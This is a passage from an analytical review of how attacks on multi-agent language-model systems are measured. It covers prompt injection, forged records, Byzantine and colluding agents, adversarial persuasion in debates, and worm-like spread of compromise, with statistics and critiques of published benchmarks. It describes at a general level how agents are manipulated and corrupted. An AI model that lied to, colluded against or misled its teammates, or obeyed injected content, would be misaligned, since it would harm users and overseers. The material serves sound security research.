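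The rescaling is a problem because it seems to make each system's score depend on the other systems tested. The published scores closely match a scale on which, for each type of attack, the worst result among all the tested systems counts as 0 and the best as 100. Llama 3.1 8B in CrewAI's sequential arrangement has a published safety score of 91, although 22% of the attacks on it succeeded. The formula gives values between −100 and 100, and simply adding 100 and halving the result would give this system a score of 49.

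A safety score of 91 therefore means "close to the best of those tested". Adding a much safer system would lower the other systems' scores. The stretching also magnifies small differences on attacks where all the systems did about equally well. One extra successful collusion in 50 cases, in place of a failed attempt, lowers a system's score on that attack by about 3 points, compared with about half a point for one extra successful direct injection. The plain success rates are a better guide than the combined score.

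### How much of a difference is noise

Each cell of the *TAMAS* results, meaning one model in one arrangement under one type of attack, rests on 50 cases. If the cases were independent draws from a larger pool of similar attacks, the 95% margin of error on a rate *p* from *n* cases would be about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a measured rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 14 percentage points either way with 50 cases. With the ten cases for a single field, it is 31 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Only a very large gap in measured rates would support a claim that the finance team is weaker than the legal team against one kind of attack.

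In Magentic-One, attacks by a Byzantine agent succeeded in 34% of cases with GPT-4 and 38% with GPT-4o, a difference of two cases. When two separate samples of 50 have rates near 50%, the rates must differ by about 20 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Collusion never succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash in Swarm, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The study has 264 cells, so about 13 true rates would be expected to lie outside their 95% intervals even if all the assumptions held.

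The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 50 cases come from only five teams. The ten attacks on the legal team, for example, are all run against the same four agents and tools. If the ten cases in each field always succeeded or failed together, the benchmark would have only five independent observations per cell, and the margin would be 44 points. Kavathekar and colleagues published intervals that allow for differences between fields, but the Swarm intervals appear to be copied from Magentic-One and don't match Swarm's own rates.

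Replaying the same attacks makes two systems easier to compare, because a tester can ignore the cases on which they agree. Suppose that, of 50 cases, six break system A but not system B, and none does the reverse. If the two were equally robust, a split that lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time, so a gap of 12 points is already decent evidence of a difference. This comparison requires results for each case, not just overall percentages. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compare results this way in *ORBIT*, a newer set of multi-agent tests, when two conditions share the same tasks.

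### Holding up every time

The percentages in *TAMAS* are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with a single run of each case. Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026) planned five runs of each of 35 tasks for 14 models in *DUMA-Bench*. The tasks cover eight kinds of weakness, such as poisoned emails, false identities and malicious notes from a collaborator.

This benchmark uses "multi-agent" narrowly, to mean one agent working with a simulated user played by GPT-4o-mini. The user is usually an ordinary customer or employee, and the hostile material is in documents, notes or tool listings. In the comparison condition, the agent does the same task without a user.

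After each run, a program replays the agent's tool calls and inspects the result. In a refund task, for instance, it checks for refunds to customers whose identity the agent never verified. In nine tasks, GPT-4o also judges what the agent wrote. The run passes only if every check passes.

Average attack success rose from 26.9% without a user to 41.1% with one, but the increase varied widely by model. For GPT-5 the rate rose from 26% to 65%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 5% to 9%. Aleksandrov and colleagues ran the GPT-5 models at their lowest reasoning setting, which may have contributed to GPT-5's increase. Conversations with a user were also about twice as long, so the study can't separate the user's influence from the effect of a longer job.

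The definition of success inflates these rates somewhat. Aleksandrov and colleagues count every run that doesn't pass as a successful attack, but several tasks are legitimate requests with little or no hostile content. An agent that mishandles a genuine refund, for example, is counted as a successful attack. The largest change in the study was in the group of tasks about phishing campaigns, where the rate rose from 2% to 62%. One of the three tasks in that group is a harmless internal announcement. The paper reports 1,960 trials per condition (five runs of every task would have made 2,450), and its significance test treats them as independent even though they are repeated runs of the same 35 tasks.

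The repeated runs allow a stricter measure, pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* trials of a task succeed from the defender's point of view. If a system passed *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. A system that passes four runs out of five has a pass^1 of 80%, a pass^2 of 60% (6 of the 10 possible pairs) and a pass^5 of zero. This is the survival curve from the previous section, read off after *k* attempts.

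If trials are independent and equally hard, a system with a 90% chance of resisting attack in each trial has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of doing so in all eight trials.

The decline was much slower in *DUMA-Bench*. For a smaller group of models that excluded the GPT-5 family, pass^1 was 72.2% and pass^5 was 59.6%. If the trials had been independent and equally difficult, pass^5 would have been about 20%. The tasks must therefore have varied widely in difficulty for these models, which nearly always passed many of them and nearly always failed others. Aleksandrov and colleagues also set the agents to answer as predictably as possible, so repeated runs differed mainly in the simulated user's wording.

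The right calculation depends on whether the attacker repeats one attack or varies them. Suppose a system always withstands nine attacks out of ten and always falls to the tenth. If an attacker picks one at random and repeats it eight times, the system has a 90% chance of surviving. If the attacker picks at random from all ten each time, the chance of surviving eight attempts is 43%. A high pass^8 shows that a system is consistent, but it is limited evidence of safety when attackers can switch attacks.

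### Does dividing the work make a system weaker?

Fixed attacks suit this question because researchers can give the same harmful task to one agent and to a team. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, did so with GPT-4o and a testing framework called SafeAgents. They reused four sets of attacks written for single agents. RedCode contains requests for harmful code, SafeArena for harmful actions on websites, and AgentHarm for other kinds of misuse, while Agent Security Bench adds malicious instructions to an innocent request. In the first three, the user has bad intentions, so those results are weak evidence about poisoned invoices.

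The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each system completed. LangGraph is another framework for building agent teams.

| Attack set | Single agent | Magentic-One, central | LangGraph, central | Swarm, hand-off | LangGraph, hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode | 63% | 84% | 53% | 73% | 25% |
| Agent Security Bench | 82% | 93% | 76% | 99% | 84% |
| SafeArena | 46% | 34% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
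| AgentHarm | 57% | 29% | 19% | 66% | 28% |

No layout is consistently the safest, and two systems with the same layout can differ more in safety than a team and a single agent do. To find out why, Arora and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read each log and record which part of the system, if any, had refused, a classification they call DHARMA. On AgentHarm, LangGraph's planner stopped 79% of the tasks. Magentic-One's planner stopped 3%, and the agents below it stopped another 52%. When Magentic-One's planner declined to write a plan, the software had no instruction to halt, so it passed the task on. This fault is easy to fix, but an overall success rate would not have revealed it.

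They also blame Magentic-One for giving agents one small step at a time. An agent told only to "click this button" can't tell that the whole job is harmful. In 66% of Magentic-One's SafeArena runs, no agent objected. The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Magentic-One completed 34% of the harmful tasks in SafeArena, fewer than the single agent, which saw the whole task. Magentic-One and LangGraph also differ in how they plan, how much they delegate and how they order the text that the model reads, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these. There is also reason for caution about the figures, because the four outcomes in one row of the published results add up to 113%.

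Agents' roles also affect whether an attack succeeds. An, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACIArena*, a benchmark of 1,356 cases, by keeping the topology fixed and changing only the descriptions of the agents' roles. An attack that almost always worked with one set of roles largely failed with another. A company that copies a "safe" topology from a paper may therefore not get the paper's failure rate.

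Those results come from GPT-4o and smaller models. Tests on newer models still find that dividing the work among agents sometimes makes a system more vulnerable. Hagag and colleagues gave harmful web tasks to undefended single agents and found attack success rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 27% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Moving Qwen3-235B from a single agent to a team under a coordinator raised its rate from 17% to 36%, with a 95% interval of 7 to 31 points for the increase. An attack counts as successful if any agent takes a harmful action, so a team has more chances to fail than a single agent. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) reports a phishing test with 72 trials per model, in which two Claude models and GPT-5.2 gave up credentials in both single-agent and multi-agent designs. Only GPT-5.4 resisted as a single agent, and it no longer did when several agents shared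 the work.

*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) goes further and argues that an attack's success depends only on the structure of the system. Its attacks worked about equally well against GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and its formula for the success rate has no term for the model. However, the formula treats the agents' messages as a product of the structure, even though the model writes them. The wide gaps between models in *ORBIT* and *DUMA-Bench* are also evidence against the claim. It may still hold when the system has no checks between agents and the attack works on every model.

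In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records among genuine files and asked 180 questions about fictional facts. The forgeries had two visible signs that they were fake, such as a date earlier than the record they claimed to correct. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself in the coding tool Claude Code, it accepted 1 false answer out of 180 for each of two kinds of forgery. When it delegated the reading to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, it accepted 20 false answers for one kind and 75 for the other. It accepted none when a second copy of Opus 5 did the reading. Delegation without a forgery also caused no errors, so the weaker reader seems to be the main cause of the errors.

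The title overstates the result a little. Haiku alone accepted 136 of the same forgeries, compared with the team's 75, so the stronger agent did catch some. The gap also depends on the choice of forgery. Wang and Mannby designed theirs so that only a careful reader would notice them. When they removed the two signs from another kind of forgery, Opus 5 accepted 175 out of 180 by itself and 173 with a helper, because it had almost no defence for delegation to weaken.

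Even with identical files, repeated runs on the same fact produced different outcomes in 13% of 3,652 pairs.

### When another model keeps the score

Kavathekar and colleagues use GPT-4o to judge outcomes that tool calls alone can't determine. They compared its labels with human ones on 140 logs using the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The score was 75% for contradicting agents, 80% for Byzantine agents and 100% for both kinds of injection, where tool calls determine the outcome. These scores are rough because there were fewer than 25 logs per attack type on average.

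The judge is least reliable for attacks whose success is least clearly defined. *TAMAS* counts an attack by contradicting agents as successful if it causes harmful output or a failed task, but the judge's written instructions require both, which would lower the measured success rate. For Byzantine agents, the judge must decide whether the corrupted agent caused the failure. But in Swarm, GPT-4o missed more than half of the required tool calls even without an attack, so many tasks would have failed anyway.

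Judges in the newer benchmarks agree with people more often. In *DUMA-Bench*, a manual check agreed with the judge on 56 of 60 decisions. In *ORBIT*, the judge matched a human grader on 91 of 100 samples and a second language model on 92.5% of about 1,300 decisions. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may make the same mistakes. These overall figures don't show whether the judges' errors raise or lower the measured attack success rate, which matters most when attacks rarely succeed.

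### Imitation tools and ageing attacks

The imitation tools in *TAMAS* bias its results in both directions. Most companies don't give their agents a tool whose only purpose is to corrupt data, so a real attacker would have to do the same harm with ordinary tools. If that is harder, the benchmark's rates are too high. But the attack tools' names reveal their purpose, which gives a careful model good reason to refuse them, and this could make the rates too low. A model that refuses to call an obviously malicious tool might still make a transfer with an ordinary payment tool after an attacker has changed the account number.

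The choice of attacks also affects the success rate. Kavathekar and colleagues tried a seventh type, in which a corrupted agent tries to persuade the others. It failed against every model in every arrangement, and they kept only the other six. Including 50 such failures would have lowered every system's average success rate by a seventh. In *ACIArena*, a program repeatedly rewrote the attacks and kept the versions that scored best across several agent systems. An and colleagues then used those versions as a fixed set. These attacks are stronger than first drafts, but they may work better against the systems used for tuning than against systems built later.

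Fixed attacks also become outdated. Explicit injected instructions often worked on the models in *TAMAS*, but they failed everywhere Wang and Mannby tried them on 2026 models. Forged records that contained no instructions still worked. A modern system could therefore score well on an old benchmark because developers have trained models against that style of attack. Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed attacks probably make defences look better than they would against an attacker who changes tactics. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, cautions that a high failure rate does not prove that such failures are common in practice.

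A shared set of attacks remains useful for comparing defences. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tests a system for filtering agents' messages and actions on six benchmarks by other researchers, including *TAMAS* and *ACIArena*. If the paper had used its own attacks instead, readers could not have told whether a low attack success rate came from a strong filter or from weak attacks.

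## Experiments that corrupt members of a team

Researchers can corrupt some members of a team to find out how much it depends on each of them. They record the team's results, replace or re-instruct one or more agents to work against the others, then record the results again. *TAMAS* includes corrupted agents among its fixed attacks. Other experiments vary the number of corrupted agents, the team's size and the order in which agents speak.

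The attacker controls a member from the start, so the failure rates leave out the difficulty of gaining that control.

### How many traitors a group can tolerate

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. They call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, including telling different colleagues different things. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that a group with *B* such members can be sure of reaching agreement only if its total size *N* satisfies

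*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1.

Tolerating one traitor therefore takes four members, and tolerating three takes ten.

Three members are too few when one of them may be corrupted. For example, a planner, a checker and a payments agent may have to agree on whether to pay or wait. A corrupted planner tells the checker to pay and the payments agent to wait. When the other two compare orders, the checker cannot tell whether the planner gave contradictory orders or the payments agent is lying about its own. Adding a fourth member solves the problem. If the planner is the traitor, the three honest agents can exchange the orders they received and all follow the majority. Signed messages also solve it, because the payments agent could then prove what the planner told it.

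The theorem covers whether honest members agree, but not whether they are right, so ten honest agents can all agree to pay a forged invoice. It also proves only that a suitable procedure exists, and assumes that honest members follow that procedure exactly.

Language models don't reliably reach agreement when some agents are corrupted. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether 15 honest agents, all using a small Llama model, could agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Corrupted agents tried to pull some of them up and others down. In theory, a group with 15 honest members can withstand up to seven corrupted ones. The honest agents agreed in 24 of 30 runs with no corrupted agents, and in none of 30 runs with six.

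Anand and Pappas then added a classical filter, which discards the highest and lowest proposals before each agent sees the rest. Agreement rose to nearly 100%. Part of this gain did not come from resisting attack, because the filter also raised agreement from 60% to 100% in a test without corrupted agents. The filter is also hard to apply to other kinds of decision. For example, the middle value in a sorted list of bank account numbers is no more likely to be correct than any other. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the idea to written answers by having each agent rate its neighbours' responses for itself, so the protection depends on the agents' judgement.

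*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) used a similar game in which corrupted agents had to send everyone the same message, which should have made them easier to resist. Adding one corrupted agent to eight honest ones still sharply reduced the rate of agreement. Most failures occurred because the honest agents ran out of time; they rarely settled on a bad number. In a payment system, this would be like a payment being blocked rather than stolen.

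The stopping rule probably made blocking easier. A game ended early only if two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, and the corrupted agents' instructions favoured continuing. With four corrupted agents in a group of twelve, one hesitant honest agent was enough to prevent a decision.

### Honest agents can be persuaded

In the classical theory, a liar can mislead honest members about the facts but can't change the rule they follow. An agent built on a language model reads other members' arguments and may accept them, so a liar may also change how it makes decisions.

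*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes debates between three agents, one of which had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Each agent answered a multiple-choice question, read the others' answers and revised its own over three rounds, and a majority vote decided the result. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

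The adversary reduced the team's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%. With GPT-3.5, the other agents' agreement with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 percentage points between the first and last rounds. With GPT-4o, agreement with the adversary fell on all four sets of questions, and accuracy rose on two of them. The large effects therefore occurred mainly with the weaker models of 2024.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the adversary holding one of the three votes, rather than from persuasion. Suppose that each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Three honest agents would produce a correct majority on about 90% of questions. If an adversary that always votes for a wrong answer replaces one of them, both remaining agents must be right, which happens only 64% of the time. The team therefore loses about 26 percentage points before anyone changes an answer.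 A drop in accuracy between the first and last rounds is better evidence of persuasion, because the adversary has a vote in both.

Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested a team that doesn't vote in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*. A leader had to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe after discussing it with an adviser. The adviser argued for a wrong friction formula, which gives 0.125 pascals instead of 0.32. The researchers ran each version of the test at least 30 times. GPT-4o mini, as the leader, accepted the wrong answer every time when it had no warning, and 43% of the time when it was instructed to beware of misleading advice.

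The kind of error also affected how well the leader caught it. In a problem about a bending beam, the leader was much better at rejecting a formula for the wrong shape than at rejecting one for the right shape but the wrong axis. A low failure rate against crude errors is therefore weak evidence that a team will resist subtle ones.

Speaking order had a large effect. The leader never accepted the wrong answer when a helpful adviser spoke before a misleading one, but accepted it in 30% of trials when the misleading adviser spoke first. In another comparison, Wiesmeier and colleagues report 46.7% for what they label as the same arrangement. The discrepancy may be due to a labelling error, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

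As leaders, GPT-4o and o3-mini never accepted the wrong answer, but with about 30 trials each, the true rate could still be as high as 12%. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) also finds that models which reason before answering resist persuasion better. But these models become much more persuasive when other agents can read their reasoning. A strong model may therefore be harder to mislead but more dangerous if an attacker corrupts it.

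### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

Under the Byzantine limit, a team of ten agents can tolerate three faulty members at once. If all ten are copies of one model, though, a message that corrupts one may corrupt them all.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much independent evidence a correlated group provides. If each pair of agents has errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging the answers of *n* agents is about as informative as averaging those of

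*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and twenty are worth about 1.9.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded less often as teams used more distinct underlying models. This fits the argument, although the added models may also have been more resistant to the attack.

*Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on a coordinator and six specialist agents that answered questions about images. In more than half of the successful attacks, several agents made the same error. Some of the attacks placed the same false material in several agents' instructions or memories, so this result does not show how often separate agents would fail together naturally.

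Similarity between agents can also help a team. If the two honest agents in a three-way debate always give the same answer, a lone liar can't win the vote without persuading them. This would eliminate the 26-point loss in the earlier example, but the team would also lose the benefit of having two honest opinions.

### Corrupting up to 80% of the team

Most experiments corrupt one or two agents, but *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that replaces 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a team with agents instructed to lie. The test compares teams with a fixed topology to teams that choose which agents to consult as they go.

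Wu and colleagues' main robustness comparison follows an earlier design in which one agent in five is attacked. Fixed teams lost between 6.5% and 12.7% of their accuracy, while adaptive teams lost less than 5%. Wu and colleagues' own system chooses agents partly by how confident their answers are, so an attacker who produced confident lies might do better against it than agents that were only told to lie.

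Results with larger shares of corrupted agents are harder to interpret because the liars are not told to coordinate. If six of ten agents lie about a question with three wrong answers and choose among them at random, each wrong answer gets about two votes, and four honest agents who know the right answer usually win. But if all six choose the same wrong answer, they outvote the honest agents. A team that withstands 60% corruption in such a test could therefore fail against a smaller group of liars with a common plan.

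The damage from a given share of corrupted agents also depends heavily on the rules for choosing whom to trust. *AEP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for communication between agents, compares three systems on coding tasks with 40% of the agents corrupted. The normalised drop in score was 1.00 under one existing protocol, 0.35 when agents broadcast their messages and 0.035 under the proposed protocol. Late in the test, agents using the proposed protocol no longer contacted the corrupted ones. Learning whom to avoid requires repeated dealings, so this strategy protects less against an agent that behaves well until a single large payment is at stake.

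### How much of the failure rate is due to the attack

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests teams of agents, including one in which an analyst, a coder and a tester work in sequence on 164 programming problems. The researchers had a language model rewrite the coder's instructions so that the coder would introduce errors that were hard to notice.

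| Condition | Problems solved | Problems failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 125 | 39 | 23.8% |
| Corrupted coder | 71 | 93 | 56.7% |

The failure rate under attack is 56.7%, but the team already fails 23.8% of problems without an attack. The attack therefore adds

56.7 − 23.8 = 32.9 percentage points.

That is 54 problems, or 58% of all the failures under attack. Attributing every failure to the corrupted coder would overstate its effect by more than two-thirds. Treating the two conditions as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 10 points.

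The subtraction gives a net effect. If the attack made the team fail 60 problems it usually solves and solve six it usually fails, the result would also be 54. Huang and colleagues found that an obvious injected error sometimes led the other agents to recheck the work and correct an older mistake as well. In one debate system, injecting errors improved performance on a text-evaluation task by as much as 12%.

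Zhou and colleagues use a different denominator, counting successful attacks only among tasks that the system solved without an attack. For Huang and colleagues' team, a net effect of 54 out of 125 would give about 43%. This measure excludes tasks that were too hard from the start, but it can count bad luck as a successful attack. A system with an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt would fail about 20% of its previously solved tasks on a second run without an attack. Zhou and colleagues count failures from the system's own hallucinations separately, but a second clean run would check for bad luck more directly.

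A measure that counts only the attacker's chosen answer can miss other errors caused by the attack. GPT-4o never accepted the adviser's answer in Wiesmeier and colleagues' pipe test, but it was correct only 62% of the time. Some of its errors may be ordinary, and some may have occurred because the adviser confused the leader. Running the same model with an honest adviser would help separate the two.

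Multi-agent teams can perform poorly even without an attack. In Berdoz and colleagues' number game, groups without corrupted agents reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that debate between cooperative models can reduce accuracy over time, because models often abandon correct answers after reading another model's reasoning. Accuracy fell even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. A fall in accuracy during a debate therefore does not by itself show that an adversary caused it.

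Defences can also do harm when there is no attack. Wiesmeier and colleagues' warning clearly helped against a misleading adviser. But when every adviser was honest, a leader given the same warning failed to reach a decision more often than leaders in some teams that included a liar. Telling Berdoz and colleagues' larger model that traitors might be present reduced agreement from 75% to 59% when there were none. A company that is rarely attacked could lose more from such a warning than it gains.

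### A corrupted team compared with a single agent

Huang and colleagues found that clean teams scored about five points higher than single agents on average. One faulty agent lowered team scores by 11 to 18 points, depending on the model and the method of corruption. A team with a faulty member therefore scored roughly 6 to 13 points lower than a single clean agent.

In Wu and colleagues' newer results, the underlying model scored an average of 74.2% by itself across nine benchmarks, and the best fixed team scored 80.1%. If the losses of 6.5% to 12.7% are in percentage points, every attacked fixed team scored lower than the single model.

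These comparisons are unfair to the team because they put an attacked team against an unattacked agent. Suppose that each agent has a 5% chance of being corrupted. If a single agent is right 70% of the time when clean and never when corrupted, its overall accuracy is 66.5%. A team of four has about a 19% chance of containing at least one corrupted agent. If its accuracy is 75% when clean and 60% otherwise, its overall accuracy is about 72%. The team in this example is more accurate overall, even though it does worse than a clean single agent whenever one of its members is corrupted.

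Adding agents increases the risk if any one of them can do the damage alone. If all four agents can transfer money without approval, the chance that an attacker controls at least one of them is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single agent. Extra agents reduce the risk when they check one another's work.

### Where the results disagree

Studies of team size seem to contradict one another. *When Allies Turn Foes* (Zhang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) put one or two adversaries into teams with one to five honest agents and found that larger teams were generally more robust. With GPT-4.1 mini and one adversary, accuracy fell by 52 points over three rounds in teams with one honest agent and by 8 points in teams with five.

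Adding honest agents also reduces the adversary's share of the team, which fell from one-half to one-sixth in that example. Zhang and colleagues' results can be used to compare a team with one twice its size that has the same share of adversaries. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between the first and third rounds.

| Model | 1 adversary, 1 honest | 2 adversaries, 2 honest | 1 adversary, 2 honest | 2 adversaries, 4 honest |
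|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 | 59 | 45 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52 | 47 | 32 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 41 | 31 | 20 |
| QwQ-32B | 14 | 47 | 5 | 14 |

Doubling the team helped two of the models, made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 and made QwQ-32B more vulnerable. Much of the apparent benefit of size therefore comes from diluting the adversary's influence. Dilution helps if an attacker can reach only one agent regardless of team size, but not if the number of corrupted agents grows with the team, as it would if all the agents read the same poisoned document.

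Amayuelas and colleagues also found higher final accuracy in larger teams, but the adversary reduced accuracy by a similar proportion during the debate. They tested team size with questions about common misconceptions, where a wrong answer may be unusually persuasive. This could partly explain why their results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, who used a mixture of general, medical and common-sense questions.

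Even without an adversary, valid agreement in Berdoz and colleagues' game fell from 47% with four agents to 33% with 16. This is probably because every honest agent had to choose the same number, whereas a debate needs only a majority. If each agent independently has a 95% chance of settling on the common answer, all members of a four-agent group will do so 81% of the time, but all members of a 16-agent group will do so only 44% of the time.

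Studies disagree about whether more debate rounds protect a team, and the results depend on when the adversary starts to speak. Amayuelas and colleagues ran debates of up to nine rounds with an adversary present throughout. Agents that had switched to a wrong answer did not switch back, so longer debates gave no protection. In one test, Zhang and colleagues kept the adversary out for the first three rounds. By then the honest agents had usually reached a stable agreement, and they were harder to mislead afterwards. They were also more robust when all agents answered at once than when they spoke in turn, because agents answering at once could not read a false claim until the next round.

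Zhang and colleagues also record the round in which each honest agent first gives the adversary's answer. They assign agents that never give in a value of one more than the number of rounds, although these trials are censored. The average therefore depends on the length of the test. If half the agents give in during round two and the rest never do, the average is 3 in a three-round test and 4.5 in a six-round test. A survival curve would show the same behaviour in both tests.

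Early evidence on central coordination comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared six teams, two for each of three structures. One faulty agent reduced performance by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in teams where all members talked to each other, and 23.7% in teams whose members worked in sequence. The paper's conclusion reports larger losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two methods of corruption, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

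Hierarchy itself may not explain the ranking. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agent at the top did well because it saw several versions of the same answer. The teams also differed in size, in their instructions and in which role was faulty. In *TAMAS*, where agents had different jobs, a central coordinator had little effect on attacks by a single corrupted agent.

Later experiments support the explanation based on multiple answers. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, a malicious agent became a single point of failure when the manager used its response directly in the final answer. Attacks succeeded slightly less often when more agents worked on the same subtask. The leader in Wiesmeier and colleagues' study was also a central coordinator, and it was often misled when it had only one adviser.

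A central planner therefore adds little protection for the four payment agents if only one agent reads each invoice. A second reader would let the planner compare two readings, and the comparison would be more useful if the second reader used a different model and answered before seeing the first reader's result.

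## How a compromise spreads between agents

In the corruption experiments, researchers chose which agents worked for the attacker. An attack can also spread from one agent to others through the messages and files they send. To study this, researchers compromise one or a few agents, then measure how many others become compromised and how quickly.

One measure of how fast a compromise spreads is the time until half the agents are compromised. That threshold is arbitrary, and a company can lose money as soon as the attack reaches its payments agent, even if every other agent is still clean.

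The mathematics and vocabulary used to describe this spread come from the study of epidemics. An "infected" agent carries the attacker's text or aim, usually in a form that it can pass on. It "recovers" if it loses the text or someone removes that text.

### Agents that chat in random pairs

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model of how an infection spreads among *N* agents. In each round, a random half of the agents act as questioners, and each talks to one answerer from the other half. An infected questioner infects a clean answerer with probability *β*, but answerers never infect questioners. Each infected agent recovers with probability *γ* per round.

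Write *c*(*t*) for the share of agents infected at the start of round *t*. A pair consists of an infected questioner and a clean answerer with probability *c*(*t*) × (1 − *c*(*t*)). There are *N*/2 pairs, so dividing the expected number of new infections by *N* gives

*c*(*t* + 1) = *c*(*t*) + *β* × *c*(*t*) × (1 − *c*(*t*)) / 2 − *γ* × *c*(*t*).

While few agents are infected, 1 − *c*(*t*) is close to 1, and the equation simplifies to

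*c*(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 + *β*/2 − *γ*) × *c*(*t*).

The infected share grows exponentially, increasing by half each round if transmission is perfect and no agent recovers. The outbreak dies out if the infection rate *β* is at most twice the recovery rate *γ*. The factor of two arises because an infected agent can infect others only when it is the questioner, which is half the time.

To calculate how long an outbreak takes, Gu and colleagues treat time as continuous. Starting from one infected agent in a large population, the number of rounds until half the agents are infected is then

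*T* = 2 / (*β* − 2*γ*) × [ln *N* + ln((*β* − 2*γ*) / (*β* − 4*γ*))],

provided that *β* is more than 4*γ*. With perfect transmission and no recovery, this is just 2 ln *N*, or about 28 rounds for a million agents. A billion agents would take only about 14 rounds more, because multiplying the population by 1,000 adds 2 ln 1,000. Working through the original equation round by round gives somewhat slower growth, with about 33 rounds for a million agents and 17 more for a billion.

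Gu and colleagues tested the model with agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read images. They put a specially altered image into one agent's memory. In groups of 256, the attack affected 90% of the agents within about 15 to 17 rounds. The model fits these results well: assuming perfect transmission and no recovery, its continuous version gives about 15 rounds and its round-by-round version gives 17.

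Recovery also slowed the spread, as expected. Agents normally stored ten images and discarded the oldest, which sometimes removed the infected one. When they stored only two, it took about 23 rounds for 90% of them to be misbehaving at once, compared with 17 or 18 when they stored ten.

In the best-known result, an image infected almost a million agents within about 31 rounds. To save computation, the researchers started by putting it into 1,024 agents instead of one. By their equation, starting from one would have added about 14 rounds. Starting from 1,024 also skipped the stage when chance matters most, since a lone infected agent has a 50% chance of being an answerer in the first round and infecting nobody.

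These agents had no tasks, and each was paired with a random partner in every round. Few companies' agents interact this freely. The researchers also tried injecting ordinary text, which infected no agents.

### When cleaned agents can be infected again

In this model, a recovered agent can be infected again immediately. Epidemiologists call such models SIS, for susceptible–infected–susceptible. If recovery made agents immune, an outbreak would eventually run out of agents to infect. Because it doesn't, the infected share of agents can settle at a level where new infections balance recoveries. In the random-pair model, that level is 1 − 2*γ*/*β*.

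The table uses the continuous equation with perfect transmission and one infected agent at the start.

| Share of infected agents that recover each round | Long-run share infected | Rounds to half of 1,000 agents | Rounds to half of 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 14 | 28 |
| 10% | 80% | 18 | 35 |
| 20% | 60% | 27 | 50 |
| 30% | 40% | never | never |
| 50% | 0% | never | never |

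With a 30% recovery rate, the infected share of agents never reaches half, but it remains at 40% in the long run. Researchers who report the time taken to infect half the agents should therefore report the long-run share too.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, applied an SIS model to OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal AI agents, which had more than 40,000 active installations. They first measured how often an infected agent infected another in an isolated test network. Over 2,250 trials, the rate ranged from 40% with the language model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. They then assumed that every agent contacts five others per cycle and that owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. Under those assumptions, between 95% and 97% of the 40,000 agents end up infected, depending on the language model.

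The assumed numbers affect the results at least as much as the measured ones. If owners clean half of all infected agents per cycle, the long-run infection level falls to between 37% and 58%. If each agent also contacts only one other agent per cycle, the outbreak dies out at the average infection rate. Zhang and colleagues did not measure contacts or cleaning in real use.

Half the agents would be infected after about 7 cycles with Minimax-M2.5 and 10 with Kimi-K2.5, according to the article's equation. The article gives two different times for near-total infection with Minimax-M2.5, about five cycles in one place and seven or eight in another. Five is too few, because even if every infected agent infected 4.2 new ones per cycle (84% of five contacts) and no two picked the same target, only about 3,800 agents would be infected after five cycles.

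### Agents that differ

A branching model describes spread by the average number of other agents that one infected agent infects before somebody removes it. If this average is above 1, an outbreak is expected to grow at first. A single average can mislead when agents differ, because two groups may keep reinfecting each other.

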